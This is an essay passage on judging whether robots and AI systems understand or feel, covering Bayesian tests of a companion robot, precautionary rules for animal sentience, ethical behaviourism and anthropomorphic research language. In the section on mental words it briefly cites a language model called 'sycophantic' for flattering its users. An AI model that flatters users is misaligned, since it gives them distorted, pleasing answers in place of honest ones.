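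When nobody can remove the obstacle, we learn little from the failure, but the obstacle isn't evidence that the ability is there. Anyone who claims the ability is there still has to provide evidence. For a machine, that evidence may come from inside, as with the network that learned clock arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find patterns in a network that contribute little to its behavior. An engineer who thinks she has found the part of the robot that revises dates should therefore switch it off and see whether the robot goes back to saying Tuesday, even when she types the sentence.

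## Reaching a verdict and wording it

A widow comes home from a funeral and talks to her companion robot in a low, flat voice. The robot says it is sorry she has had a hard day. The next morning she tells her daughter, "This companion robot understands that I am sad."

The daughter takes this as a functional claim, meaning that the robot works out how her mother feels from what she says and how she says it, and uses the result to choose its replies. The rival explanation is that a low, flat voice triggers a comforting phrase. The robot works offline, so nobody can be operating it from elsewhere, and the daughter treats these two explanations as the only possibilities.

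All the numbers in this example are invented. The robot was cheap and is advertised as having a tone sensor, so the daughter starts with odds of 1 to 19 (a probability of 5 per cent) that it understands. The conversation after the funeral doesn't change this. A robot that understood would have a 90 per cent chance of comforting someone who sounded sad, and so would a robot with the trigger. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and even a hundred similar evenings would leave the probability at 5 per cent.

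The daughter therefore asks her mother to say something sad in a cheerful voice. Her mother says brightly, "My oldest friend died on Sunday," and the robot answers that losing her must be painful. A robot that understood would reply fittingly to such a remark 80 per cent of the time. A robot with the trigger would do so only 10 per cent of the time, perhaps by luck or because it also responds to a few words. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so the odds rise to 8 to 19 and the probability to 8 ÷ 27, or about 30 per cent. The claim is now six times as probable as before, but still probably false. If the robot had heard the remark properly and replied "How lovely!", the probability would have fallen to about 1 per cent.

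Someone who began at 25 per cent instead of 5 would be at about 73 per cent after the same reply. *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience* (Seth and Dienes, 2017) suggests using starting odds to bring in evidence from several sources. The daughter's sources are a price and an advertisement, so a sceptical brother could fairly ask her for better ones.

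### Why similar tests add less

Her mother could now make another sad remark in a cheerful voice. If the robot passed and the daughter multiplied the odds by 8 again, they would be 64 to 19, a probability of 77 per cent. A third success would raise it to 96 per cent. But this calculation assumes that, under each explanation, passing one test makes passing the next no more likely. If the robot passed because it has a list of sad words that includes "died", it will probably pass again when her mother says that her neighbour's cat has died.

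Suppose a robot that has passed once would pass again 90 per cent of the time if it understands and 75 per cent of the time if it relies on triggers. The second success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and raises the probability that the robot understands from 30 to 34 per cent. The daughter would learn more from a remark that a robot relying on triggers would get wrong. Her mother could say in a tired voice, "I cried all through my granddaughter's wedding, it was so beautiful." The voice and the word "cried" should both trigger sympathy, but the fitting reply is to be pleased for her.

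| What the robot does | If it understands | If it relies on triggers | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts someone who sounds sad | 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |
| Replies fittingly to sad news in a cheerful voice | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% |
| Does so again with a similar remark | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Replies fittingly to the wedding remark | 60% | 10% | 6 | 75% |

None of these tests separates understanding from feeling. A robot that understood and felt sorry for the widow should reply just as well as one that understood and felt nothing, so the ratio between those two is 1. If the daughter thought beforehand that one in 100 robots that understand sadness also feel sympathy, she should still think so after all four observations. The probability that this robot feels sympathy rises from 0.05 to 0.75 per cent, but only because the robot is now more likely to understand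 sadness.

### What the costs of error should change

The daughter must decide how far to rely on the robot. She could have it message her whenever her mother seems sad. If it understands, she will hear about bad days she would have missed, and if it doesn't, she will make some unnecessary phone calls. She could also stop phoning in the evenings, trusting the robot to notice if anything is wrong. That would save her a little time if it understands, but if it doesn't, her mother could be miserable for weeks without anyone knowing.

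Suppose the large benefit and the large harm are each worth ten units, and the small ones one unit. The messages are then worthwhile if the probability of understanding is above 1 ÷ 11, or 9 per cent, but she should stop phoning only if it is above 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent. The same estimate of 75 per cent therefore supports both turning on the messages and continuing to phone. She would be mistaken to lower her estimate just because relying on the robot could go badly wrong, and the conservative version of Morgan's canon is mistaken in a similar way if its only justification is that over-attribution is harmful.

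Governments face this kind of decision about animals that may feel pain. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, points out that fisheries catch one to three trillion wild fish a year, so waiting for certainty could allow enormous suffering. Under his proposed evidence rule, lawmakers should treat a whole order of animals as sentient if experiments of normal scientific quality have found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. Under his proposed action rule, animal protection law should then cover that order in some form.

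Credible indicators of pain include learning to take painkillers, avoiding places where something harmful happened, and weighing harm against other goals, as hermit crabs do when they put up with stronger shocks to keep a better shell. Birch thinks the crab experiments are enough to justify protecting the whole order of decapods, roughly 15,000 species that include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. He doesn't go beyond the order because animals outside it, such as krill, are too distantly related to crabs for the evidence to apply to them. Existing rules often cover a whole class, such as mammals. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) give precedent, consistency and simplicity as the reasons.

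Birch applies his evidence rule only to drafting laws, and he doesn't want experimenters to lower their standards. So although he calls the rule "epistemic", it doesn't make belief depend on the consequences of error. A legislator can accept that shrimps are sentient for the purposes of a law, in Datteri's sense of accepting a claim without believing it, and still think they probably aren't.

The proposal's history shows the risk of relying on one indicator. In 2005, an expert panel advised the European Union to protect decapods used in research, mainly because morphine had affected crabs' defensive responses. The EU dropped the plan after biomedical researchers objected. In 2011, another study cast doubt on the morphine evidence, though Birch thought the shell experiments had by then compensated for this weakness. After other researchers commented on his proposal, he accepted in *Refining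 the precautionary framework* (2017) that a single indicator may sometimes call for urgent research rather than immediate protection.

Birch's rules would need changes before anyone could apply them to robots. Because of the gaming problem, behavioural indicators are less reliable in a robot that learned from human data. Robots also have no equivalent of a taxonomic order. Two robots that look identical may run different software, and an update can change either one. A precautionary rule for robots would therefore have to apply to particular software versions and use indicators that imitation can't easily explain.

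### Whether behaviour settles how to treat a robot

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being with moral status, we should give it the same status. Something has moral status if there are moral limits on how we may treat it, whatever we would prefer. On this view, if a robot dog yelps, cowers and avoids whoever kicked it, as a living dog would, we owe it what we owe the dog.

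Danaher accepts that the capacity to feel may be what gives a being its moral status, but he argues that we can only find out about feelings through behaviour, which he defines broadly enough to include brain activity. He imagines doctors telling someone that their spouse of 20 years is an alien with a silicon-based body. The spouse is as loving as ever, and it would be cruel to withdraw moral status because of the silicon. Danaher also allows that a robot's behaviour can deceive us, but he thinks that only more behaviour can reveal this. If a friend limps into your office and you see him jumping up and down the next day, you have reason to think he was pretending.

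Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that people don't infer moral status directly from behaviour. When a dog yelps after a kick, they infer that it feels pain, because pain best explains the yelp, and they conclude from this that kicking it is wrong. If we are looking for the best explanation, we have no reason to ignore evidence other than behaviour. A robot dog may yelp because it feels pain or because engineers designed it to yelp. It has no nerves and shares no ancestors with us, and nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain. Even if somebody did, adding pain would complicate the design without making the robot work any better. The robot's design therefore explains the yelp much better than pain does.

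Danaher had considered a similar objection. He pointed out that breeders design animals and parents may one day design children through genetic engineering, but nobody would deny those children moral status. In reply, Smids claims only that knowing about the design removes the reason for inferring pain in this case, not that designed things can't have moral status.

Smids has the better argument about evidence. The story of the alien spouse is persuasive because the doctors' discovery of silicon doesn't explain 20 years of affection. If they had instead discovered that a company had programmed the spouse to act lovingly, that would be a rival explanation, and much more disturbing. Danaher could count what happens inside the robot as behaviour under his broad definition. But then a robot that only acts like a dog on the outside would no longer count as equivalent to one, and he and Smids would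 disagree about much less.

Danaher is right that a standard can't protect anyone if it can't be applied. The precautionary approach deals with this without treating the yelp as proof. We lose almost nothing by not kicking the robot dog, so even a tiny chance that it feels pain is reason enough not to. More generous treatment can harm people, however. Smids mentions people who give a robot time and care that other people needed more, or who risk their lives to save one.

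### Words that assume the answer

Programmers can build a verdict into the names they choose. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". The web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage, in which he says that such a programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott says the programmer should instead call the main loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) gives another of McDermott's examples. A program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind seems to know something about happiness, but it no longer seems to when "state of mind" is renamed G1073.

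The same test works for a robot component called EMPATHY, renamed G0034. If G0034 plays a soothing phrase whenever the pitch of a voice drops, few people would say it empathises. If it combines a person's words, her voice and what she said last week into an estimate of her mood, and this estimate affects everything the robot says to her, the name EMPATHY is easier to defend.

A careful verdict includes what the robot does, how someone tested it, and which rival explanations the tests ruled out. The daughter could write: "With nobody operating it, the robot replied appropriately to sad news in a cheerful voice and to happy news in a tired one. A robot that only reacted to tone of voice or to a list of sad words would probably have got at least one of these wrong. I think there's about a 75% chance that it keeps track of how Mum feels. I haven't tested whether it feels anything itself." After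 that, she can say "it understands" for short, because her readers will know what she means.

In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) worry about "rich psychological terms" such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind". Psychologists already disagree about when these apply to animals, so engineers who use them more loosely will be misunderstood. Some also have moral implications. For example, a reader told that a system is an "intrinsically motivated agent" may conclude that it has desires or is responsible for what it does. Shevlin and Halina don't object to "memory", which has a separate technical meaning in computing, or to "learning", which is broad enough to cover machines.

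Shevlin and Halina's best example is ToMnet, a program that observed many simple agents moving around a grid and learned to predict their movements. It passed a false-belief test, and its makers described it as having a machine theory of mind. According to Shevlin and Halina, psychologists would say that it reads behaviour. If so, ToMnet is important for research on apes, because it shows that reading behaviour can be enough to pass such a test, as Povinelli and Vonk had argued. Calling it theory of mind would have hidden this, though someone would have to examine the network to be sure which description is right.

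They also suggest inventing new words. Image-recognition systems can outperform people on some medical scans yet make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as taking a toaster for an emu. The word "perception" conveys neither this strength nor this weakness, but a new term could cover both.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how many research abstracts contain at least one anthropomorphic sentence. For each sentence about a system, model or network, they used a language model to estimate how well "he" or "she" would fit in place of its name, compared with "it". A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if its score, log(P(he or she) ÷ P(it)), is above zero, meaning that the human pronouns fit better. Among 41,836 abstracts in the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers on language technology, the share with such a sentence rose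 from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022.

They found a further rise in computer science preprints from 2023 and 2024, especially those about large language models. However, the percentages in their text range from 34 to 48, while their graph's scale runs from 12 to 30, so only the direction of this trend is safe to cite. In the ACL collection, papers on dialogue, ethics and the inner workings of models had the highest rates, and part of the rise there may reflect more research on those subjects. The figures describe how researchers write, but they don't measure how often researchers are wrong, because the method can't tell a mistaken attribution from a correct one.

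### When to keep mental words

Ibrahim and Cheng accept that this language gives people an intuitive grasp of complicated systems and has suggested successful techniques, such as having a model write out its reasoning step by step. They don't want to ban it, but they think researchers rely on it too much. For instance, people who call a model "sycophantic" because it flatters its users may try to correct it by telling it to be more independent, and overlook remedies that don't treat it as a person.

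Mental words are most useful when they predict well. If the daughter hears that "the robot thinks your mother is in the garden", she can predict that it will take the phone there, call her mother's name there, and stop once someone tells it that her mother has come in. An engineer could make the same predictions from the stored location and the rules for updating it, but most owners couldn't. It is reasonable to keep the word if it predicts better than a simpler rule, and to say where its predictions fail, for example that the robot may go on "thinking" the mother is in the garden even though her wet coat is hanging in the hall.

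Replacing a mental word with a mechanical one can also introduce an error. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws use verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "score", which are often clearer. But if the daughter wrote that the robot "detects sadness in the voice", she would contradict her own results, because the robot also replied well when the voice was cheerful. Brookings also states flatly that AI systems have no intent or understanding, which is itself a verdict that needs evidence.

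Brookings' advice about responsibility is more useful. Brookings would reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and would have laws name who built a system, who set its thresholds and who uses its output. If the robot fails to send a message on a bad evening, "The robot decided not to tell me" leaves the daughter with nobody to complain to, whereas "The manufacturer set it to send a message only after three sad remarks" shows her whom to ask for a different setting.

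### Disclosure and less humanlike design

Companies can also try to prevent over-attribution by telling people they are dealing with a machine or by making the machine less humanlike. The evidence on both remedies is mostly indirect.

Owners of companion robots already know that the robots are machines, but Freire and colleagues warn that knowing this may not stop people from responding to a system as if it had a mind. Smids cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle's observation that people respond socially to a robot that makes eye contact, even shortly after being told how it does so. But he also notes that most people, if asked, deny that social robots really have emotions, so a warning would correct few false beliefs. Wallkötter's experiments with the NAO robot do not settle whether a warning would work either, because they compared two descriptions of a robot, neither of which was a warning.

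Specific disclosures seem more promising than general ones. The widow already knows that she is talking to a robot, so hearing "I am a robot" wouldn't help her. But she might have a false belief about its memory that "I keep what you tell me for a week and then delete it" would correct. Researchers could give such a notice to a randomly chosen half of a group of owners, and later ask all of them what their robot remembers and whether it has feelings. The notice would succeed if it corrected false answers and left true ones alone. If researchers only checked whether people rated the robot's mind lower, they would count under-attribution as a success.

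There is better evidence that humanlike features raise attributions of mind. Removing them might lower attributions, but how much probably depends on what designers remove. Martini's mechanical and humanoid heads got almost the same ratings, so swapping one for the other might make no difference. A robot without a face can still hold a conversation, which may be the strongest cue. Brookings says only that fewer humanlike cues "may" reduce overreliance in areas such as mental health and education.

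Smids gives a different reason for caution about robots that look just like people. If such robots had little or no moral status, we could become unsure of the moral status of everyone we met, since any of them might be a robot.

According to Brookings, emerging laws in California and New York address emotional dependence and excessive trust by requiring disclosures when people interact with simulated personas. Brookings describes them as rules for chatbots and doesn't discuss robots. They might cover a companion robot that uses a chatbot to talk, depending on how each law defines the product. Even then, a written notice in an app would be of little use to a widow who only talks to the robot aloud.
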